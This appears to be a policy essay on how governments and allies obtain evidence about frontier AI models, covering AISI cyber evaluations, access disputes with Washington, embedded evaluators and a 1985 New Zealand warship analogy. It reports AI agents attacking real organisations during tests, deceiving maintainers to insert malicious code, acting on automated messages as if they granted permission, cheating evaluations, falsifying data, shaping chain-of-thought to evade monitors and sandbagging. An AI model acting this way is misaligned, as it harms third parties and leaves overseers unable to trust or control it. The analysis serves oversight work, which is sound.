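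The result also depends on how long the tester lets the model work. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A richer or more patient attacker might do better, so 3 in 10 is closer to a minimum than to a measure of the model's full ability. Opus 4.6 had the same limit, but some much older models had only a tenth of it, which exaggerates the progress since then.

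Testers also have to check that a success is genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI found a simple case in a biology test where models had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some early versions of Astra worked out the number from a test software setting whose name included "single_true". A tester who reads only the final scores will miss this, so AISI also examines the record of what the model did.

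The simulated company had no security staff monitoring it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had directed it to and given it access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* noted that no model had done that before.

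### What a minister can conclude from ten attempts

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate above or below 30%, because luck affects the result. The standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, which excludes success rates that would make the observed result very surprising.

The bottom of the exact interval is the success rate *p* at which three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

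$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025$$

This gives a *p* of about 7%. The top is the rate at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 65%. The same calculation for the other results gives similarly wide intervals:

| Model | Simulation | Attempts completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
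| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

In April, a minister could safely conclude that the model was able to carry out the whole simulated attack. One success would have been enough to show this, because a model would not complete all 32 steps by accident. The exact success rate hardly matters for a decision such as telling hospitals to update their software, because an attacker can try again. If the true rate were only 7%, ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. At 30%, the chance would be 97%. The attacker's odds would be somewhat worse against a real network, because a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

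The minister could not conclude that Mythos Preview would break into three out of ten real companies. More attempts at The Last Ones would narrow the interval but would not make the simulation more like a defended network.

It would also be a mistake to tell Parliament in May that the model had become twice as dangerous. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, luck would produce a gap of at least three about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint, or about eight billion tokens in total at 100 million per attempt. The later checkpoint probably was better, and the main evidence is that it also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one did not.

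### From private report to public finding

AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can then fix the problems, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The public may get a shorter version, get it later, or get it from the developer. AISI published its assessment of Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI summarised AISI's findings on Astra in a system card dated 3 September, and AISI published its own account of the main test on 28 September. For most of that month, allied officials could read the British government's findings only in OpenAI's summary.

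OpenAI published findings that reflect badly on Astra, along with AISI's complaint that it had not had enough time. This is somewhat reassuring, but a reader cannot tell whether the developer left out other criticism.

### The July runs on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It switched off the developers' classifiers and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, which made one of the models, the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. The instructions did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

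In ten of the runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the process. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

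Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), since both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from the same run. The exact confidence intervals are 10–36% and 0.1–15%, but they assume independent runs. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI doubts that this mistake explains all the misbehavior, since some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

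The 21% figure therefore describes that experiment and is a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do elsewhere. But the runs showed that an agent could behave like this for days without anyone asking it to.

The first of these actions took place on 25 July. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped the runs within an hour. No staff or software had been monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI has since been adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and it planned to have METR review the incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports similar accidents at developers. In the month before, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that their models hacked real organisations or websites during safety tests. A government that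 wants its own version of AISI has to pay for containment as well as testers.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated one

For Astra, AISI built a test of the same kind of behaviour with no connection to the real internet. Other language models simulated the network and wrote the replies that Astra's tools appeared to receive. In the test, Astra had a difficult cybersecurity task, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

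Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%, interval about 9–15%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%, interval about 0.05–1.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clearer instructions, which anyone using such a model can write, therefore cut the rate by a factor of about 30 but did not eliminate the attacks.

In a sample of the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning discussed the limits of the task every time. Astra tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated.

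### Comparing the developers' claims with AISI's findings

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find security weaknesses better than most humans. AISI's results are consistent with this, since it also found a clear improvement over earlier models. But AISI compared models with each other and estimated how long a person would take, so it did not directly test Anthropic's comparison with humans.

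OpenAI and AISI reported conflicting findings about Astra. OpenAI claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised limits. Its evidence includes a set of extremely hard cyber tasks in which the company planted an easier, forbidden target. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. But AISI reported on 28 September that, in AISI's simulations, Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

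Both results could be right. In OpenAI's test the tempting target was one planted system close to the task, while in AISI's it was what looked like the whole internet. A more capable model may also complete an attack that a weaker one would start and abandon, which would raise Astra's rate even if Astra were no more willing to attack. OpenAI warns that its test covers only two planted systems and provides little evidence about other tasks.

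The other outside evidence mostly favours OpenAI. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI looked for signs that Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being told to, and found none. Overall, Astra seems to behave better than its predecessor in many settings and worse in at least one important one. An official who had read only OpenAI's summary could easily have missed the worse behaviour.

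OpenAI and AISI also agree that Astra has much more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought. This is a concern because a model that can shape its reasoning can also hide things from a tester who reads it. Both organizations gave the models instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. OpenAI found that Astra complied 61% of the time in reasoning of medium length, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's figures were 93% and 48%, which differ from OpenAI's because the tests were different.

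### When the model suspects a test

Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo saw this in 41% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will look too good. For example, if it suspected a test in half of its runs and never misbehaved in those, its true rate of misbehaviour would be double the measured rate, so Apollo's 17 in 10,000 would become 34. But this correction works only if the model always writes its suspicions down, and nobody can be sure that it does. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

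Suspecting that a test is simulated can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's network was simulated, and sometimes pointed to real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the network was simulated, the 12% would be much less alarming. However, models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly deciding that they were fake. AISI has been running follow-up experiments to measure how much the suspicion matters.

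The real world is the most convincing test environment, but AISI learned in July why it cannot simply test there. Developers can instead build tests from their records of real work. OpenAI took more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had Astra redo the last stage of each with simulated tools. When a judging model had to pick out the genuine record, it chose the simulated one 43% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in about 10% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's. An outside tester could use this method only if the developer shared its records.

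A model could also fail on purpose, which testers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nothing in these results suggests that Astra sandbags unprompted. Still, the possibility makes failure on a capability test much harder to interpret than success. Mythos Preview proved that it could carry out a 32-step attack by completing one, but a model that fails may be unable or unwilling. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In the meantime, it is safer for a government to treat a poor score as weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

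### Working through somebody else's interface

AISI normally has access to the model only through an interface. It therefore cannot retrain the model, as someone who stole the weights could, or look inside it for signs of deception. It also cannot be sure that the developer has kept the same version and filters throughout the tests.

A tester can catch a large change by asking the same 200 control questions at the start and end of the evaluation. A fall in the score from 50% to 35% would be unlikely to happen by chance, but a small change would go unnoticed. The developer might also train its next model on the test questions, so a careful tester writes new ones each time and keeps some back.

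Missing reasoning is harder to work around. According to OpenAI, AISI is concerned that gaps in the reasoning summaries could undermine the monitoring it plans to use in its own cyber evaluations. The tester therefore needs the developer's help both to run dangerous tests safely and to understand the results.

Testers also have little time. AISI did not finish testing how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent. Some problems may not appear within a few days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic acknowledged the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only later, when Anthropic's staff were using the model under monitoring. AISI saves some time with software that stops repeating a test once the answer is precise enough, and it continues testing after release.

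The model the public gets may differ from the one AISI tested. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same name and were about a month apart. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. A tester can rerun part of the evaluation on the public version and compare the scores. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the tested file, though somebody would still have to check that the public service runs that file.

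All of this depends on the developer continuing to cooperate. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand access, but AISI has to give developers a reason to invite it. It can find faults that the developer missed, and as a government body it has access to national security information that the companies lack. Even so, testers can lose access to the next model entirely, as the withholding of Mythos 5.1 showed.

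Most allies are further removed from the testing than Britain is. Germany issued a joint statement on AI security with Britain in June 2026, and Australia's new AI safety institute agreed in May to share research findings with AISI. These links should give both countries better information than a company's announcement would. But unless they can also run the model, they will receive AISI's conclusions much as British ministers do, without the ministers' right to call in the people who did the tests.

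## When the holder withdraws access

AISI usually runs frontier models on the developers' own servers, so it loses access to a model as soon as the developer cuts the connection. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Both restrictions were short, but a government without access had to judge the models from other people's reports.

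### The June ban

Allies had unequal access even before Washington stepped in. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview while Germany's BSI could only talk to Anthropic about it. In May, the European Union and Japan were also seeking access, on different terms.

In June, the US government used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public model in the same class and had stronger safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the restrictions as temporary. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. It may have had little choice, because a website can estimate a user's country but not their nationality.

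Washington said there was a risk of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic complied but suggested that the problem was narrow. AISI specialises in testing for jailbreaks, but a foreign researcher who used the models as an ordinary customer could no longer check which side was right. To end the dispute, according to ITPro, Anthropic tightened the safeguards and offered the US government more early access. American agencies were therefore better able to examine Anthropic's future models than they had been before. By late July, AISI was running Mythos 5 in its cyber tests.

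### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. This suggests that the government had a say in access, but does not show that it told Anthropic to leave AISI out. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

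AISI had tested Mythos 5 in July, so it could reasonably assume that Mythos 5.1 was at least as capable, but not that it would misbehave as often, because a developer can change that between versions. Testing the new model's public sibling, the successor to Fable 5, would not have helped much either. Fable 5 passed high-risk questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If its successor did the same, a tester who asked it for help with a cyberattack would mostly have been measuring Opus 4.8.

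On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give their new models to AISI before American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover the models launched that week.

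The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says American developers could now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

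### What officials have confirmed

Much of this sequence comes from people whom the newspapers did not name.

| Claim | On the record | Known only from press reports |
|---|---|---|
| AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 at its launch | AISI and Anthropic both said that only US organisations had the model | That Anthropic was following a White House request |
| The White House asked for American tests first | No named official | The request itself, from a US official and another person (Politico) and a British official (Bloomberg) |
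| Washington dropped the request | Narayan said that Britain had worked with Washington to keep its access, and that AISI was testing new models | That the Trump administration reversed an earlier decision |

The request probably happened, because an American and a British official independently described it to different news organisations. Neither company has confirmed it. Stan reports that both refused to comment and that the White House did not reply to questions.

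The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as saying that the government had been working "to retain access", which let him avoid admitting that Britain had lost any. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but press reports of the September request had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Access to Argon was valuable because Google had restricted it to vetted cybersecurity experts, but it does not show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or any other model that the request covered.

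When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. He was still "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

### Why Washington wanted to go first

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a serious reason if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Whoever has the model first can repair their own systems before an attacker finds the same flaws, and each additional tester increases the risk that the model or its discoveries will leak. Washington could also have cited AISI's recent accident in July, when agents AISI was testing took action against real people and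 organisations, as a reason for caution, but it does not seem to have done so.

The official also said that American review had been the policy for "every new frontier model" and that the developers were American companies. AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in September. Both tests are compatible with that policy if American agencies had finished with the models first. The executive order of June 2026 had given Washington a voluntary preview ahead of other partners, so the September request may have been an attempt to enforce that priority. The government had shut down two of Anthropic's products in June, which gave companies good reason to treat even a voluntary request as binding.

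The British government argues for shared testing on the grounds that the risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro. On 22 October, for example, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use (as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). British and American websites run the same software, so a flaw that threatens one country's systems usually threatens the other's. American testers who found such a flaw could protect Britain by reporting it to the software's maintainers, but they could also keep it secret until American agencies had protected themselves, leaving Britain exposed in the meantime.

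Testing in turn also leaves less time for whoever goes second. Suppose a developer allows 14 days for outside tests and will not move its launch date. If American agencies take the first ten, AISI has four, whereas both would have the full 14 if they tested at the same time. AISI had already complained that it had too little time with Astra. An ally that goes second may also receive a model that the developer has changed after the American tests. The changes may well make the model safer, but the ally will not learn what was wrong with the earlier version unless someone tells it.

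The US government could address its concern without excluding Britain by letting both countries start together, requiring the same security at both sites and agreeing on who hears first about a newly discovered flaw. That would give up the American head start, which an administration that sees AI as a contest for national dominance may want for its own sake.

### Relying on American test reports

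An ally that cannot run a model might instead read the results of the American government's tests. The centre that produces them, CAISSI (called CAISI until this autumn), has become less dependable over the year. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of its parent institute has also served as its acting director.

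Khanna's August letter had asked about one missing subject, propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. An ally therefore could not tell whether the centre had found nothing in a particular American model, had found something and kept it secret, or had never tested the model.

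Even when the centre was publishing, its best-known evaluations were of Chinese open-weight models, which allies could test themselves. Allies received the fewest American findings on closed American models, for which they needed them most.

The centre's independence was also in doubt. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worried that the administration might tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

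Neither outcome would give allies a right to the results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy (N+). If he is right, a better-funded CAISSI might produce more findings and show allies fewer of them. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports could be very useful to allies, but only if Washington shares them.

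### Evaluators whom the company picks

Developers can also let outside researchers work inside the company. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced pilot agreements with four organisations.

Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. Transluce will check whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough, and in 2027 it plans to study how the company uses them to decide on releases. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers (Infobae, *OpenAI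 incorporará investigadores externos*, 2026).

This access is better than AISI's in some respects. Apollo's six people will work within OpenAI for four months, compared with the three days Apollo had with Astra. They can see training data, code, records of some training processes and intermediate checkpoints, so they may be able to find out whether the training rewarded deception, which a government cannot do by testing a finished model through an interface. METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns, but only within the training run that OpenAI has chosen.

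OpenAI chose the four organisations and in many cases approves the individual researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

The choice of periods could matter a lot. Suppose a model tried to get round its safeguards in three weeks of a year, and the evaluators could read the records of ten weeks. If they picked the ten at random, they would miss all three bad weeks about 52% of the time:

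$$\frac{42 \times 41 \times 40}{52 \times 51 \times 50} \approx 0.52$$

They could report the chance that they had missed something, so a reader would know how much weight to give a clean result. If OpenAI helped to choose the weeks, nobody could calculate that chance. OpenAI might choose fairly, but an ally would have to take that on trust.

Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replied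 that evaluators could ask to speak to others, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Money is another possible source of influence. OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests. METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Goodfire, by contrast, sells its own software for analysing models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. An ally should ask each evaluator about fees and future business before relying on its conclusions.

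### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

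Suppose an employee says that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo would look for the gap in the system's logs. If it could not see those logs, it would ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could not publish what the employee had said, but it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

That right to describe the limits is probably the agreement's most useful term for an ally. Outsiders normally cannot tell whether a company has removed a bad result, but here they would at least know that evidence was missing. They still could not tell whether that evidence was damaging or merely confidential, so a report with large gaps would deserve little weight.

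Nightingale's researchers have warned that the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models would work against their users (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). The amount of material is also a problem. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack in the summer, they had six days on site in total. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

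The arrangement also depends on Washington. Apollo is a London organisation, so another ban on foreign nationals like the one in June could remove some of its team mid-assessment. An ally that relied on Apollo's findings as a fallback for its own access might then lose both at once.

### Joint tests without the newest models

Allies can test together with less help from the developers. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched a network of public AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The participating governments choose and pay their own testers and publish the results jointly.

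In the first exercise, specialists from several institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. A second exercise, in 2025, compared two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A third examined agents. Small differences in how the institutes set up their tests could change the results, and an institute working alone might not have discovered this.

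These exercises cannot replace access to a closed model. Institutes without access to Mythos 5.1 could not have learned what it could do, however closely they cooperated. The United States is also a member, so the network is a poor place to challenge American restrictions.

But the joint tests can make another institute's findings easier to trust. Suppose Norway and Britain both run a set of hacking tasks on five open-weight models and get nearly the same scores. If AISI then reports how a closed model did on those tasks, Norway will have good reason to believe that the score means what AISI says it does. Norway would still have to trust AISI about which version it tested and whether the developer had interfered.

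The two countries are considering closer work of this kind. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November, commits ministers only to explore several areas of collaboration. One would have AISI and AI Norway share good testing practice and exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The statement makes no specific promise about results from unreleased models. AISI's agreements with developers may restrict what it can pass on, much as originator control restricts the sharing of intelligence.

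| Source of the findings | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who decides what to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | The US government | The US government | The US government |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators | OpenAI | Varies; OpenAI supplies computing power for Apollo's tests | The evaluator, after OpenAI's redactions |
| The international network | Participating governments | Each government pays its own staff | The participants together |

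The network is the only source for which the dominant holder has sole control over none of the three decisions, but it also has the least access to the newest models.

### What gives an ally leverage

Britain had spent three years making its testers useful to developers. AISI had found weaknesses that OpenAI missed, and this skill helps explain why Britain got access to Mythos Preview when Germany did not. The skill did not protect Britain in September, because the objection came from the White House, which gains less than developers do from free testing of their products. Britain could try to make AISI useful to Washington as well. Because CAISSI is so small, American officials might value a second team that could repeat its results and look for what it had missed.

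On 24 October, the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, more than ten times what CAISSI receives in a year. The money may help Britain keep its access, but it probably does not explain the reversal, which happened almost two weeks before the announcement.

Access to a large market is a more obvious source of leverage. A government can refuse to buy a model it has not tested, or make testing a legal condition of sale. But this puts pressure on the company, which has to obey its own government first. In June, Anthropic withdrew these two models from every customer in the world, so a British threat to close the UK market would hardly have changed its decision. Foreign customers have more influence when they give developers a reason to lobby the US government on their behalf, which probably requires several countries to act together.

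In October, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out that Britain did not sign. Britain may have seen more to gain from dealing with Washington directly. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, also hopes to get a global AI pact through the G20, which will need American and Chinese agreement (enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*).

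British ministers have also hinted at legislation. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Britain had not yet drafted a law, so American officials had little reason to fear one.

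Intelligence ties are the hardest influence to assess because officials seldom discuss them. Britain is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, but the September request still applied to it. The relationship may have helped afterwards by giving British officials people to call. Narayan publicly credited talks at the UN General Assembly and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying. Neither account shows whether Britain offered anything in return.

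The dispute resembles that of 1946, when the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain needed 12 years and its own hydrogen bomb to regain access. This time access apparently returned 17 days after Politico's report, even though Britain has no frontier model of its own to trade. The difference is largely legal, because reversing the 1946 cutoff took an act of Congress, while the White House could withdraw its request at any time. It can make another request just as easily.

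The reversal also seems to apply only to Britain. Press reports mention no foreign institute other than AISI, so Germany, Japan and Norway cannot assume that the reversal covers them. If they rely on AISI for information about American models, the next White House request to withhold a model from Britain will affect them too.

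## Making entry conditional on proof

AISI has to persuade developers to let it test their models, and the White House can undo the arrangement with a request. An ally that controls something the holder wants, such as a port, a market or a government contract, can set a condition instead. It can keep the holder's ship or product out until it gets an answer it accepts, so the holder also loses something by staying silent. An ally that asks for evidence as a favour often has to go ahead even if it gets none.

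Answering one ally invites others to ask the same question, so the holder has to consider them too. Suppose a port visit is worth 10 points to a navy, and the navy loses 1 point of secrecy for each country that learns it can demand an answer. The navy should answer and make the visit if five countries would ask, but stay away if thirty would. The US Navy faced this kind of choice in New Zealand in 1985.

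### Neither confirm nor deny

From the 1950s, American officials would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. They gave this answer for every ship because, if they had denied that unarmed ships carried weapons, a refusal to comment would have identified the armed ones. Since the answer was equally likely for both kinds of ship, neither enemies nor allies could use it to tell whether a ship was armed.

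Most allies put up with this. Japan had pledged to keep nuclear weapons off its territory, and the United States was required to consult it before bringing any in. Because Washington had not asked for consultation, Japanese governments told the public that visiting ships carried no nuclear weapons. In 2010, a panel set up by Japan's foreign ministry concluded that a tacit understanding between the two governments had let nuclear-armed ships visit without consultation.

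New Zealand's Labour Party, led by David Lange, won the election of July 1984 and announced a ban on nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed ships. The government could check in a reference book whether a ship was nuclear-powered, because navies do not hide which of their ships have reactors, but it had no such source for nuclear weapons. According to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, the United States decided to test the new government's resolve and in late 1984 requested a visit by the guided-missile destroyer USS Buchanan.

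### What Wellington could work out for itself

The Buchanan was an old ship with conventional engines. It had a launcher for ASROC, an anti-submarine rocket that could take either an ordinary or a nuclear warhead. Anyone on the quay could see the launcher, but not which warheads were in the magazine.

New Zealand's officials concluded that the ship was "most unlikely" to be nuclear-armed, according to The Spinoff's *‘Turd in a punchbowl’*. Richard Armitage, then a senior Pentagon official, later complained that any New Zealand officer could have told Lange that such an old ship was very unlikely even to be able to carry nuclear weapons. He was probably wrong about that, given the ship's launcher, but the officials broadly agreed with him that it was unlikely to be carrying any.

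Their advice did not satisfy Geoffrey Palmer, the deputy prime minister, who told The Spinoff that it was "inherently ambiguous" because it left the American policy intact. Lange was on the Pacific islands of Tokelau and hard to reach when leaks in Australia and the United States made the request public.

The officials and Palmer could both have been right, because the officials were judging one ship, while Palmer also had to think about a rule for later ones. If each visiting ship had a 5% chance of carrying nuclear weapons, independently of the others, a government that admitted 20 ships would have about a 64% chance of admitting at least one that carried them.

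New Zealand refused the visit on 4 February 1985, and the Buchanan went to Sydney instead. The Los Angeles Times (1985) pointed out that New Zealand's policy in practice barred every American warship that could carry nuclear weapons, whether or not it did. The refusal kept out a ship that probably had no nuclear weapons aboard, and New Zealand learned nothing more about it.

### What the refusal cost

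The United States suspended training with New Zealand's forces (Stars and Stripes, 2016) and stopped sharing much of its intelligence. The two countries were allies under ANZUS, a 1951 security treaty that also included Australia. In 1986, Secretary of State George Shultz said the United States would no longer "extend its security responsibility to New Zealand". The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific*, which strongly opposed the ban, quotes his statement. The treaty stayed in force between the United States and Australia.

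This was a harsh response to the loss of one minor port. One explanation, from a comment quoted by the Nautilus Institute, is that Washington was much less worried about New Zealand than about its more important allies, especially Japan, and that cutting military ties was enough to warn them against doing the same. Those allies correspond to the other 29 countries in the earlier example.

Lange tried to compromise in September 1985 by saying that New Zealand would stop expecting Washington to declare which ships were nuclear-armed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Zealand to Soften Stance on U.S. Ship Visits*, his government would instead decide for itself from the "assessment, advice and intelligence that we acquire".

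The offer did not solve Washington's problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American policy also required the host country to keep quiet about anything it knew. If New Zealand approved one ship and refused the next, it would publicly signal which ships it thought were unarmed and which might be armed. A Soviet analyst might have taken these decisions seriously, because New Zealand had been an American intelligence partner and could have had inside knowledge. Losing American intelligence also made it harder for New Zealand to judge the ships accurately.

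New Zealand was able to bear the loss of the alliance. Lange called it a "price we are prepared to pay", and in a 1989 poll 52% of New Zealanders said they would rather break defence ties than admit nuclear-armed ships (NZHistory). New Zealand had no hostile neighbour, so it could manage without a promise of American protection more easily than Japan or West Germany could have.

### The prime minister has to be satisfied

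Parliament wrote Lange's approach into law on 8 June 1987. Section 9 of the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* (NZLII, 1987) requires the prime minister to consider all the available information and advice, including advice on New Zealand's strategic interests. But the prime minister may let a foreign warship visit only if satisfied that the ship will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device, so a prime minister who has doubts must refuse entry even if an ally wants the visit.

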